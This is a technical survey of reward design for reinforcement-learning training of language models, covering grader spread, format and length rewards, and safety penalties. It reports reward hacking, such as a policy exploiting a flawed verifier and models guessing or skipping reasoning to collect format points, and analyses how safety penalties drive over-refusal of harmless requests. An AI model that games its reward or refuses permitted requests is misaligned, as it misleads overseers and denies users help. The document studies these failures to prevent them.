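A learned grader's scores can also have too little spread. In the slide experiments of Pan and colleagues, about 30% of groups had tied rewards under a vision-language model, compared with 0.14% under rule-based measurements. The grader, GPT-5-mini, already gave the untrained model's slides an average of 4.65 out of 5, which left little room for higher scores. The larger GPT-5.2 also gave conservative scores to a wide range of slides, and its ratings correlated only weakly (about 0.22) with those of human annotators. It accepted nearly every slide's aspect ratio, even when the slide was almost square.

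The comparison of 30% with 0.14% slightly overstates the rules' advantage, because the rules produced four mostly continuous measurements per slide, and such numbers rarely tie exactly whether or not the measurements are any good. The human ratings are better evidence. Training on GPT-5-mini's visual ratings raised the average human score from 3.31 to 3.35, while training on the summed rule-based rewards raised it to 3.44. GPT-5-mini rated slides from the policy trained on its own ratings slightly higher than slides from the rule-trained policy, 4.75 to 4.73.

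If developers add a grader like this to a verifier, the verifier alone determines the reward differences in every group where the grader's scores tie. If they use the grader alone, dividing by the spread enlarges any small differences that remain. *RLPR* (2025), which uses a probability as the reward where no verifier exists, filters out prompts whose rewards have a low standard deviation and reports that this stabilizes training. The filter removes these prompts whether the grader missed real differences or the responses were equally good.

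Verifiers have the same problem as the policy improves. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report on two vision-language models from Zhipu AI, describes a pilot run in which the policy was more than 90% accurate on over half of all prompts after 200 steps. The developers therefore sampled more groups than they needed and kept those with the most even split of right and wrong answers. They set the number of extra groups from the share that had recently been all right or all wrong. If that share was 40%, they sampled 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7, times as many groups as they needed. Choosing even splits also keeps the verifier's spread near its maximum of 0.5.

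### Should a learned grader return pass or fail?

Making the learned grader binary puts it on the same scale as the verifier. Its standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, and it can't give one response a score far above the rest. The balance between the two still depends on their pass rates, and a strict or lenient grader will produce more groups in which every response gets the same score.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report from StepFun, supports the binary option for agent tasks. An intermediate grade often didn't match experts' preferences, so the developers mapped the grader's outputs to asymmetric binary rewards, and they report clearer learning signals and faster convergence. But Pan and colleagues found that asking their vision-language graders for binary outputs instead of a score did not make them better at detecting layout faults, which suggests that the graders weren't perceiving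 the faults.

*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu et al., 2025) compared binary and soft rewards on school maths questions with free-form reference answers. A binary rule that checked whether the response contained the reference answer raised accuracy from 43.4% to 57.2%. A soft rule that scored how many words the response shared with the reference lowered accuracy from 43.4% to 41.7%. Word overlap is a poor measure of correctness, so this result is stronger evidence against that particular score than against soft scores in general.

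Their preferred soft reward was the probability that a learned grader assigned to the verdict "correct". They report that it scaled better than the binary rule, especially with unstructured answers and more training data. But that comparison changes both the grader and the kind of score, and the grader matters a lot. Training with a 72-billion-parameter model as the grader reached 62.7% on maths, against 58.8% with a 7-billion-parameter one.

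The main argument for graded scores is that pass/fail scores discard information about near misses. *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026) proves that a binary reward can only rank perfect responses above imperfect ones, so all its ranking errors come from pairs of imperfect responses that differ in quality. In a group of eight with one perfect response and seven imperfect ones of different quality, a binary reward orders 7 of the 28 pairs and leaves 21 tied. A graded reward orders all 28 correctly if the grades are right.

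Learned graders don't always use their full scale. *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained a verifier to rate answers from 0 to 10 when the true labels were only right or wrong, and warns that a squared-error objective often pushes the ratings to the extremes. The paper instead maps each rating to a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 and uses a logarithmic reward. A rating of 10 gets a reward of −0.11 if the answer is right and −2.30 if it is wrong, while a 5 gets −0.69 either way. A verifier that is only 60% sure therefore averages −0.69 with a 5 and −0.98 with a 10, so it does better with the 5.

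Experiments comparing graded and binary rewards need to treat groups with tied rewards the same way in both conditions. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) resampled these groups in its graded runs but not in its binary control, because resampling would have hidden the stalled training that the control was meant to show. That is a fair way to show the stall, but part of any gap between the graded and binary results will come from the resampling. A developer choosing between the two rewards would also want to see a binary run with resampling.

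### Sending each prompt to one kind of grader

The other way to avoid adding the two scores is to score each prompt with either a verifier or a reward model. *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Xiaomi, describes a router that picks the reward function by task type. Every reward is normalized to between 0 and 1, and there is no format reward. *Step 3.5 Flash* splits its prompts the same way. Model-based verifiers score the science and maths prompts, and in a test over 450 training steps they beat a rule-based checker by 2.0% on average. For prompts without a checkable answer, a reward model compares the response with a fixed reference and returns its confidence that the response is better.

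Zhipu's developers also routed most of their prompts, and chose the form of the reward by task. Maths answers got 0 or 1. Text recognition got 1 − d/n, where d is the edit distance between the response and the correct text, and n is the length of the longer one. Locating objects in an image got the fraction of boxes that overlapped the correct ones closely enough. Open-ended tasks got a reward model's score.

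When only one component scores each group, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation removes differences in scale between graders. The share of prompts sent to each grader then acts as its coefficient, and Zhipu set these shares after pilot runs on each kind of task. The balance can still drift during training. Suppose half the prompts go to a verifier and half to a reward model, with eight responses per prompt, and the policy reaches a 95% pass rate on the verifiable half. About 66% of the verifier's groups will then be all correct and produce no update, so the verifier will supply only about a quarter of the groups that do.

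Routing also doesn't protect one kind of task from a bad verifier on another, because all the tasks train the same policy. In one of Zhipu's runs, the science and maths verifier was carefully tuned, but the verifier for questions about several images had a flaw that the policy learned to exploit. After step 150, the science and maths reward stopped growing and scores on the related benchmarks fell sharply. With good verifiers, training on four kinds of task together beat training on any one of them in three of five areas, but not in locating objects or operating graphical interfaces.

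Some prompts also need both kinds of grading. A maths answer should be correct and readable, but a verifier checks only correctness. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives each prompt its own list of criteria, checks the verifiable ones with code, and combines the results into one reward, so fully and partly verifiable prompts can share a GRPO run. If a prompt has only verifiable criteria, this reduces to ordinary verifier training. If it has both kinds, the criteria whose scores vary most will still have the most influence on the reward.

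## Why do format and length rewards max out first, and what does that do to correctness?

Format and length checks usually score a response 0 or 1, like a correctness verifier, so their rewards are no larger in scale. They still tend to dominate early training because a new policy often passes them on some responses and fails on others, but only occasionally answers hard questions correctly. Once nearly every response passes, the check provides little training signal. By then the policy may have lost behaviors it needs to answer correctly, such as long reasoning or tool use.

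### The easy reward comes first

Take a policy that starts with half its responses in the right format and 5% of its answers correct. Both components have a coefficient of 1. If every group matched these averages, the spreads would change like this as training went on:

| Point in training | Responses in the right format | Correct answers | Format's spread | Correctness's spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
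| Start | 50% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Format mostly learned | 90% | 5% | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Format saturated | 99% | 5% | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy improving | 99% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.46 |

At the start, format has on average more than twice the influence of correctness, and the imbalance is greater in many individual groups. With 5% accuracy, about 44% of groups of 16 contain no correct answer, so only format can affect the update in those groups.

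Format is also easier to learn than its spread alone suggests, because the same few tokens earn the reward on every prompt. Groups from different prompts therefore push the parameters in much the same direction. Solving a geometry problem and solving a probability problem, by contrast, call for different changes. A length limit is like a format check, since stopping sooner helps meet it on any question.

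Once the format reward saturates, a group produces no update if every response in it has the right format and the wrong answer. If the policy still almost never answers correctly, training stalls. If it sometimes answers correctly, the correctness reward drives the updates, but the early phase has already changed the policy.

That change can be hard to undo, because GRPO can only reinforce responses that the policy samples. If the policy now uses a tool in 1% of its responses, only about 8% of groups of eight contain a tool-using response, so GRPO can rarely reward tool use even if the tool is very useful.

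### Shorter answers and harder problems

Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs show this most clearly for length. They trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters for 500 steps on competition-level problems, with 16 responses per question. A response earned 1 for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens, and the training code cut off every response at 8,000. Before training, the model often exceeded the 4,000-token limit, in 35% of its responses to MATH, a standard set of problems, and 91.5% of its responses to AIME problems.

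The length reward reached its maximum within roughly the first 100 steps, and the correctness reward fell over the same period. This happened under both GRPO and GDPO, which scales each component separately within the group. Both rewards were 0 or 1, so a difference in scale can't explain the result. The model could meet the length limit by writing less, which was much easier than solving more problems.

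Correctness later recovered and kept rising under GDPO, but under GRPO it recovered less well and began to decline after about 400 steps. The longest response in each batch also grew sharply, even though the average length reward stayed almost perfect. A saturated average can hide a few very long responses, so it's worth logging the maximum length too.

The loss of accuracy fell mostly on hard problems, though some loss may be acceptable in exchange for the shorter answers the length reward was meant to produce. All three models that Liu and colleagues trained this way finished below their starting accuracy on AIME, where most of their original responses had exceeded the length limit. On the easier AMC problems, their accuracy stayed level or improved.

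Another run supports the explanation that the length reward caused the early drop. Liu and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for a short response only if the answer was also correct. The model's correctness dipped slightly at first, then gradually recovered.

Responses can also grow too long when a format check is too loose. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained base models (models that had only learned to predict text) of up to a trillion parameters, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 1 for the required tags. When they compared two versions of the format check on a 104-billion-parameter model, responses kept growing under the looser one with no improvement in reward, while the stricter one made the model stop properly. Their first training stage also summed the loss over all tokens, which favours long responses, so the loose check probably failed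 to limit the growth rather than causing it.

### A guess is safer than a tool call

In *FrameThinker*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model to answer questions about long videos. The model first sees a few frames and can then request more over several turns. Before reinforcement learning, it learned the syntax for these requests through supervised training on 2,392 worked examples.

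When He and colleagues included a format reward, the model's use of these actions fell rapidly early in training. They attribute the drop to the size of the format reward, which was comparable to the accuracy reward. The model could collect the format reward at little risk by answering immediately, even with a random guess, whereas trying an action could lead to a syntax error and no reward.

Some arithmetic shows how strongly the size of the payment matters. Let an immediate answer always have the right format and be correct 28% of the time, which is about what the untrained model scored on their Video-Holmes benchmark. Let looking at more frames raise accuracy to 50%, except that some share of these attempts break the format and earn 0. If a correct answer earns 1, looking at more frames has the higher expected reward only when the share of broken attempts is below these limits:

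| Format reward | Highest share of broken attempts at which using the tool still pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44% |
| 0.1 | 37% |
| 1 | 15% |

A model that breaks the format in a quarter of its attempts should learn to use the tool in the first two cases and to guess in the third, even though the tool is equally useful in all three.

Rewarding actions directly didn't solve the problem. He and colleagues tried a bonus for carrying out an action regardless of the final answer, but the model often learned to repeat one simple action in a loop while its reasoning turned into repetitive text. They also tried a small reward for each extra turn. The number of turns rose at first, but training soon became unstable and collapsed, even when the model received this reward only for correct answers. They settled on a bonus for particular actions in attempts that ended in a correct answer.

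A fall in tool use does not always reduce accuracy, though. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), a study of models that use tools to inspect images, found that tool use fell towards zero under standard reinforcement learning while accuracy improved. A bonus for using tools made the model call them much more often but raised accuracy only modestly. So the drop in actions in the *FrameThinker* experiment shows that the format reward changed the model's behaviour, but accuracy is the better measure of whether the change did harm.

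### Format points for wrong answers

In the extreme case, a model's format reward is 1 and its accuracy is 0. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, calls this a cold-start problem. The developers add a small reward for showing work and boxing the final answer, so that the model has something to learn before it can solve the problems. The model learns to produce tidy, confident answers that are wrong, but the reward rises, so training appears to be going well.

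Verma explains this with an illustrative drawing of the two curves and mentions that users often report it in community threads. That is decent evidence that the failure is familiar to people who train models, but it doesn't show how often it happens or how long it lasts.

The same book does include a training log that shows the conditions that make this possible. Verma trained a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition maths with a pass/fail reward and eight attempts per prompt. In about 70% of the steps, the reward and the loss were both 0 because every attempt was wrong. In the steps with some successes, the average reward was 0.48. If the run had also rewarded format, any differences in format would have determined the whole update in the steps where every attempt was wrong.

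Verma's fix is to multiply the two rewards instead of adding them, so a wrong answer earns nothing however neat it is. But groups with no correct answer still provide no training signal about correctness.

### Should format earn a reward of its own?

Several groups decided not to reward format separately. In *InftyThink+*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason in rounds, passing a written summary from each round to the next. An invalid format ends the attempt, so the model already loses the task reward when it makes a formatting error. They also worried that a separate format reward would favour matching the template over reasoning well. Because an invalid action stops the attempt before the model can answer, He and colleagues dropped their format reward.

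*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) uses a simpler reward, which is 1 if the answer between two tags matches the reference and 0 otherwise. There is no separate format reward, but an answer outside the tags scores 0. With a suitable prompt, even a base model used the tags in most of its responses, and the correctness reward then quickly reinforced their use. In preliminary experiments, more complicated rewards were unnecessary and could lead to reward hacking.

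*Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (2025) gives a response a reward of 1 only if it has both the right structure and the right tool call, and 0 otherwise. The paper reports that this binary reward worked best in its comparisons.

Other developers found a format reward useful or even necessary. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the developers used different starting models, parsers and reward sizes.

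#### Does the starting model already follow the format?

If a model already follows the required format when training starts, the format reward is saturated from the first step, and adding it should make little difference. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found this in *RM-R1*, where they trained models to judge which of two responses is better, with a reward of 1 for the right verdict and −1 for the wrong one. Adding a format reward made no significant difference to performance, which they attribute to the models having learned to format their responses in an earlier stage. *TPRU* (2026), on understanding sequences of images, reports only a marginal drop in performance when a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model was trained without the format reward.

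A harsh format rule can hurt a base model that doesn't yet know the format. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) tested a rule that gave −1 to any response without its final answer in a box. Many base models can't follow this rule well at first, so it penalized correct reasoning that lacked a box. With Llama 3.1 8B, response length rose quickly early in training, but performance didn't improve. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the rule from the start, yet it still did worse in later stages. A strict rule may therefore do harm even when the format reward is saturated from the start, perhaps because occasional failures still bring a large penalty.

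Supervised training can teach the format before any reward is involved. Yan and colleagues and He and colleagues both did this, which helps explain why neither needed a format reward. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) found that a small tool-using model, with 1.5 billion parameters, often collapsed when reinforcement learning started without supervised training first. The model began to confuse the markers that open a tool call with those that end a turn. Supervised training on tool-use examples beforehand stabilized it. A second model, with 1.7 billion parameters, still collapsed occasionally after the same preparation, but it reached much higher performance first.

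#### Does a broken format cost the model its answer?

A parser enforces only the parts of the format that it needs to find the answer. In *Think Twice*, Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to compare two responses in two turns, first choosing the relevant criteria and then examining the responses against them. When they removed the format checks, the model learned to skip the reasoning and give only its final verdict. The verdict could be correct without the reasoning, so the accuracy reward did not preserve it.

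Yan and colleagues' argument therefore holds for structure that the task requires, such as the valid summary their model needs to continue to the next round, but not for structure that developers want for other reasons, such as reasoning that people can read.

Even when broken formats do cause failures, a separate format reward can help if success is rare and comes late. *Agent World Model* (2026) trained agents in simulated environments over up to 20 turns, with 16 attempts per task. A reward for correctly formatted steps quickly reduced format errors to a low level and cut the average time to run an attempt by about 27%. Without it, errors stayed above 20% after 50 training steps, and task completion levelled off below 40%. An agent can fail a long task for many reasons, so the final outcome gives little information about the effect of any one malformed call. The format reward also varies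 among failed attempts, so the agent can learn from groups in which every attempt fails.

This same property did harm in the *FrameThinker* experiment, probably because the video model could skip its actions and still earn the format reward, whereas an agent in a simulated environment can rarely finish its task without calling tools. Developers can check for this before training by calculating the reward for a well-formatted response that does as little of the task as possible.

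A model can also lose a format it has already learned. *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use* (2026) compared seven rewards for a model that answers questions by searching a database of linked facts. When only exactly matching answers were rewarded, none of the 3,531 test outputs had a valid format by the end. Another reward encouraged using different kinds of tools but gave no credit for format. With that reward, the model answered 32.2% of questions correctly at step 100. By step 150 it was putting its search requests inside its private reasoning, by step 200 the requests no longer parsed, and by step 250 accuracy was close to 0.

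The model in that second run had learned the format in supervised training, and a weak KL penalty let the model drift away from it. A saturated format reward would have given a training signal again as soon as some responses in a group broke the format and others didn't, which is a reason to keep the check even when it contributes nothing on most steps.

#### How large is the payment?

Jiao and colleagues gave a malformed response −100, a wrong verdict −10 and a right verdict 0. They wanted the model to learn the format first, and these rewards push it to do so. In a group of eight with four right verdicts and four wrong ones, the advantages are 1 and −1. If one of the wrong responses is malformed instead, it gets −2.62, the right verdicts get 0.51 and the three remaining wrong verdicts get 0.20. The gap between right and wrong verdicts shrinks from 2 to 0.31, and training reinforces the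 three wrong verdicts because they are well formed.

Once malformed responses stop appearing, the penalty no longer varies between responses and the verdicts regain their full influence. The developers chose this order deliberately, and it worked for this task because the required format included the reasoning they wanted. If a bare guess could satisfy the format, the same penalty would teach the model to guess.

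In most recent recipes, the format reward has the same scale as the accuracy reward or a smaller one. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) gives a format reward of 0 or 1 on every question. It adds a pass/fail verifier for questions with checkable answers and a learned grader that scores open-ended ones from −5 to 5. *As the Story Unfolds* (2026), which trains a model to identify the characters in a film, adds a format reward to the number of characters identified correctly, so format counts for less in films with a large cast. *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (2026) trains a model to locate objects in images. Its accuracy reward is the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap, divided by the total area the two cover, and its format reward is 0.1 times the fraction of steps with a readable box.

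| Recipe | Format component | Accuracy component | Format range : accuracy range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | −100 or 0 | −10 or 0 | 10 : 1 |
| Tang and colleagues | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 : 1 |
| Liu and colleagues, tool calling | 0 or 1 | −3 to 3 | 1 : 6 |
| *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, open-ended questions | 0 or 1 | −5 to 5 | 1 : 10 |
| *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 1 | 1 : 10 |
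| *As the Story Unfolds* | Fixed, no coefficient | 1 per character | Depends on the film |
| *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* | Nothing on its own | 1 if format and tool call are both right | None |
| *Open-Reasoner-Zero* | None | 0 or 1 | None |

The ratios are only a rough guide to influence, because a component rarely uses its whole range within one group. In the object-locating recipe, for example, when every box in a group misses the target completely, only the format score can differ, so the coefficient of 0.1 does not keep format from dominating.

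## How do large safety penalties lead a model to refuse harmless requests?

Over-refusal happens when a model refuses requests it should have answered, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a program. Large safety penalties can cause it in two ways. A refusal passes almost any safety check on any prompt, so large penalties can give refusing the highest expected reward. The penalties can also vary so much within a group of responses that differences in helpfulness barely affect the update.

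### When refusing earns more than answering

Suppose a helpful answer to a harmless question earns 1 and a refusal earns 0. A safety grader wrongly flags 5% of the answers, and the training code subtracts a penalty P from each flagged answer. Answering then earns 1 − 0.05P on average. With a penalty of 10 this is 0.5, so answering is better. At 20 the two choices earn the same, and at 25 answering earns −0.25. A policy that maximizes average reward will refuse at that penalty, even though the grader would pass 95% of its answers.

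More generally, refusing pays when

f × P > g

where f is the share of answers the grader flags and g is the gap between the helpfulness scores of an answer and a refusal. The threshold falls quickly as flags become more common or the gap shrinks:

| Share of answers flagged | Penalty above which refusing pays, if g = 1 | Same, if g = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 20 |
| 5% | 20 | 4 |
| 20% | 5 | 1 |

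A gap of 0.2 would mean that the reward model scores a polite refusal nearly as highly as a real answer.

The flag rate also differs between prompts. Suppose the grader flags 1% of answers to ordinary questions and 30% of answers to questions containing words like "kill". With a penalty of 10, the average reward for answering is 0.9 for an ordinary question and −2 for an alarming-sounding one. The policy learns to refuse only the alarming-sounding questions, so its average helpfulness may hardly change.

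Large safety penalties can teach a model to refuse harmless requests even when every penalty is correct. If the policy can't tell a harmless question from a harmful one with similar wording, penalizing it for answering the harmful one will also teach it to refuse the harmless one.

### When the penalty drowns out helpfulness

A large penalty can weaken the helpfulness signal even when answering has the higher expected reward. Suppose the grader flags one response in a group of eight and the penalty is 25. The penalty's spread is 25 × √(1/8 × 7/8), or about 8.3. If helpfulness has a spread of 0.3 and is unrelated to the flag, its effective weight is below 0.04. The flagged response gets an advantage of about −2.6, and the other seven get about 0.4 each, almost regardless of how helpful they are.

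A single flag can even reverse the signal about refusing. Suppose seven of the eight responses answer the question and earn 1 for helpfulness, and the eighth refuses and earns 0:

| Response | Advantage if no answer is flagged | Advantage if one answer is flagged at −25 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | −2.65 | 0.27 |
| Unflagged answer | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Flagged answer | none in the group | −2.64 |

The flag turns a strong push against refusing into a mild push towards it. In this group, that happens whenever the penalty exceeds 7, because the mean reward then drops below 0. With a penalty of 2.5, the refusal's advantage would still be negative, at −0.67.

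The threshold of 20 from the earlier illustration applies to methods that keep the size of a rare penalty, such as plain PPO. GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, so a penalty of 250 has almost the same effect on the group in the table as a penalty of 25. If the grader flags 5% of answers, about 70% of groups with seven answers and one refusal contain no flag, and training pushes hard against refusing in those groups. Across all groups with seven answers and one refusal, training favors refusing on average only when the grader flags more than about 22% of answers, regardless of the penalty's size. A flag rate that high is quite possible on prompts that sound dangerous.

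### Safe RLHF: a penalty that changes during training

A fixed penalty is hard to choose because the right size depends on the flag rate, which changes as the policy learns. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trains with PPO and replaces the fixed penalty with one that rises while the model is too harmful and falls once it is safe enough.

The method starts with annotators marking each response as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, without trading one off against the other. Separating the questions made annotators agree more often: 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

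Dai and colleagues then used these labels to train a reward model that scores helpfulness and a cost model that scores harm. They trained the cost model on the safe and unsafe labels as well as the rankings, so a positive cost means harmful and a negative cost means harmless. A reward model's zero point has no such meaning.

During reinforcement learning, the policy maximizes the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. A multiplier, λ, sets how much cost counts. After each update, the training code changes λ according to

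ln λ (new) = ln λ (old) + α × λ × (average cost − limit)

where α is a learning rate. In the first round α was 0.01 and λ started at 1. If the average cost were 5 above the limit, λ would rise from 1 to 1.05. If λ had already reached 4, the same excess would raise it to 4.9, so the penalty climbs faster as it grows. An average cost below the limit makes λ fall.

The last step combines the advantages from the two models:

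A = (A_reward − λ × A_cost) / (1 + λ)

The two weights add up to 1, so helpfulness has half the weight when λ = 1 and only a fifth when λ = 4. Dividing by 1 + λ stops a large λ from inflating the whole update by shrinking the helpfulness signal. Each term's influence also depends on how much its advantages vary. If the cost advantages vary three times as much as the reward advantages, λ = 4 gives cost twelve times the influence of helpfulness.

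Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, and collected new prompts and annotations for each round. The share of harmful responses on their evaluation prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. The model's Elo score, a rating computed here from human raters' pairwise comparisons, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. Both the new data and the new algorithm contributed to these gains.

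A separate experiment compared the multiplier, which changed during training, with seven fixed weights on the cost. Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 favoured helpfulness too much, and weights of 5, 10 and 100 favoured harmlessness too much. Weights of 1 and 2 were better balanced but still did worse than the multiplier. This is decent evidence for adjusting the penalty, although the experiment used one small model and GPT-4 judged the results. The experiment didn't measure how often the models refused harmless requests.

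Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, interpret the best λ as the penalty per unit of harm at which the model's average harm exactly meets the limit, unless the model already meets the limit with no penalty. They use this λ to choose among a fixed model's responses instead of retraining the model.

### Safe on average, unsafe on some prompts

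Limiting the average cost allows very cautious responses to make up for harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this safety compensation. In the paper's example, a model answers one prompt with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0, although the second response is harmful.

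The same flaw can encourage over-refusal. While λ is above 0, lowering a response's cost from −5 to −10 raises its reward, even though the response was already safe at −5. A firmer refusal may therefore score higher than a careful answer.

Peng and colleagues' remedy, rectified policy optimization, counts only costs above 0. The policy trains on helpfulness alone when a response is safe, and on the combined advantage when it isn't. They compared this with Safe RLHF on two starting models:

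| Starting model | Training | Safe responses, by the cost model | Change in helpfulness score | Safe responses, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 44.0% | – | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.6% | −0.71 | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | Rectified | 96.1% | +1.01 | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 41.6% | – | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | 76.7% | −1.20 | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Rectified | 91.5% | +0.16 | 68.6% |

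The rectified method was safer and more helpful in both cases. The cost model also supplied the training signal, so GPT-4's ratings, on a different set of prompts, are the more independent check. These ratings are much lower but put the methods in the same order.

The rectified penalty's multiplier never falls, and it rises whenever any response in the batch has a positive cost. If the cost model wrongly flags a few harmless answers in every batch, the multiplier will keep rising until it reaches the developers' cap. False positives are therefore a bigger problem for this method than for Safe RLHF, where a low average cost brings the multiplier back down.

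### Rule Based Rewards: fitting the penalty to the helpfulness score

In 2024, OpenAI tried a different approach and calculated before training how large the safety component needed to be. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, 2024) began with a reward model trained only on helpfulness and added a safety score based on simple statements about a response, such as that it refuses, contains a short apology or judges the user. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the safety score is a weighted sum of these probabilities.

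To fit the weights, they generated four responses to each safety-related prompt with a known ranking. For a request the model should refuse, these were a good refusal, two flawed refusals and a response with the disallowed content. For every pair with a better and a worse response, they minimized

max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

where R is the total reward, including the helpfulness score. The loss is zero once the better response leads by at least 1, so the weights have no reason to grow further.

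This fit ties the size of the safety component to the scale of the reward model's scores. Suppose the reward model gives a harmful answer 4 and a good refusal 1. For the refusal to come out ahead by a margin of 1, the rules must favour it by at least 4. If the scores were 0.4 and 0.1, the rules would need to favour it by only 1.3. The rules also rank refusals below answers on harmless prompts, so the same fit covers over-refusal.

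The weights number only about 20 for each type of prompt, and fitting them takes a few minutes on a laptop. Mu and colleagues needed 518 human-labelled responses, which they used to tune the grader's instructions. They then trained a model about the size of GPT-4 with PPO and compared it with two baselines, one trained only for helpfulness and one that also learned from human safety ratings:

| Training | Responses without disallowed content | Harmless requests refused | F1 | XSTest requests refused | Safe responses to unsafe WildChat prompts |
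|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 1.9% | 95.8 | 0.5% | 69.3% |
| Human safety ratings | 100.0% | 15.3% | 91.7 | 4.5% | 99.8% |
| Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 3.0% | 97.1 | 0.5% | 96.0% |

Human graders produced the scores in the first two columns. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of responses without disallowed content and the share of harmless requests answered. XSTest is a public set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and WildChat is a collection of real conversations with a chatbot.

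The rules removed most of the over-refusal caused by the human ratings, with a small loss of safety. The helpfulness-only model had nearly as high an F1 score as the model trained with the rules (95.8 against 97.1) but responded safely to only 69% of the unsafe WildChat prompts, so a model that almost never refuses can still get a high combined score.

Mu and colleagues also tested hand-set weights on a smaller model. They gave an ideal response 1, a response with disallowed content −1 and the others values in between, and then multiplied everything by 10. Two column headings in their table of results appear to be swapped, so the columns below follow the paper's description of the findings:

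| Safety signal | Responses without disallowed content | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 84.9% | 95.6% |
| Fitted weights | 94.5% | 93.7% |
| Hand-set weights | 96.2% | 90.3% |
| Hand-set weights × 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% |
| Human safety ratings | 99.3% | 75.3% |

Larger weights made the model safer but also made it refuse more harmless requests. Still, multiplying every weight by 10 reduced the share of harmless requests it answered by only 2.6 percentage points. One likely reason is that the rules also penalized refusing harmless requests, so the larger weights strengthened that penalty along with the incentive to refuse harmful ones. Larger weights also raised the share of refusals in the ideal style from 2.9% to 67.5%.

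### Safe-completions: multiplying safety by helpfulness

By 2025 OpenAI had stopped adding the two scores for safety-related prompts. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the reward used to train GPT-5:

r = h × s

Here h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation of OpenAI's content policy has s = 0, and a borderline one has a value between 0 and 1. The helpfulness score covers both direct help with the request and indirect help, such as clearly explaining a refusal or offering a safe alternative. In 2023, Meta had already combined separate safety and helpfulness scores for Llama 2 by choosing one of the two instead of adding them.

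Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores, instead of adding them, weakens the incentive to refuse because a flagged answer loses only its own helpfulness score. If the grader wrongly flags 5% of answers that would otherwise earn 1, answering still earns 0.95 on average. Refusing earns a higher reward only if the refusal has a helpfulness score above 0.95. In the earlier group of eight, with one flagged answer and one bare refusal, multiplication gives the refusal an advantage of −1.73 instead of 0.27.

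Multiplying the safety score s by the helpfulness score h also gives the policy more information about how to respond to harmful requests. A bare refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it earns little, while a refusal that points to something useful earns more. However, the product does not make safety a strict limit. A response with s = 0.8 and h = 1 earns 0.8, which is more than a fully safe response with h = 0.7 earns. If every response in a group has s = 0, they all earn 0, so the reward does not show which one was least harmful.

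Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts sampled from ChatGPT use. The first pair was o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse, and GPT-5 Thinking. These two models also differ in many other ways. The models in the second pair differed only in safety training. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model marked each response as safe or unsafe and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

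In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made responses safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and left safety similar on benign and malicious ones. Across the comparisons, it also made the remaining failures less severe and the safe responses substantially more helpful. These results are good evidence for the approach as a whole, but they don't isolate the effect of multiplying the scores, because the method also used different supervised examples, which taught the model to give partial answers.

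### An explicit penalty for over-refusal

Another option is to penalize refusals of harmless requests directly. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that take images and text. Its framework, SAFE-PRO, also trains the model to ask a question when a request is ambiguous. The reward gives safety a weight of 1.0, the over-refusal penalty 0.3, helpfulness 0.2, and a bonus for asking few questions 0.05.

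In early experiments with nearly equal weights on safety and over-refusal, the model oscillated between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests. With the final weights, removing the over-refusal penalty raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from 19.7% to 33.5%. The share of harmful dialogues that ended in an unsafe response also rose slightly, from 15.8% to 18.0%, so removing the penalty didn't make the model safer.

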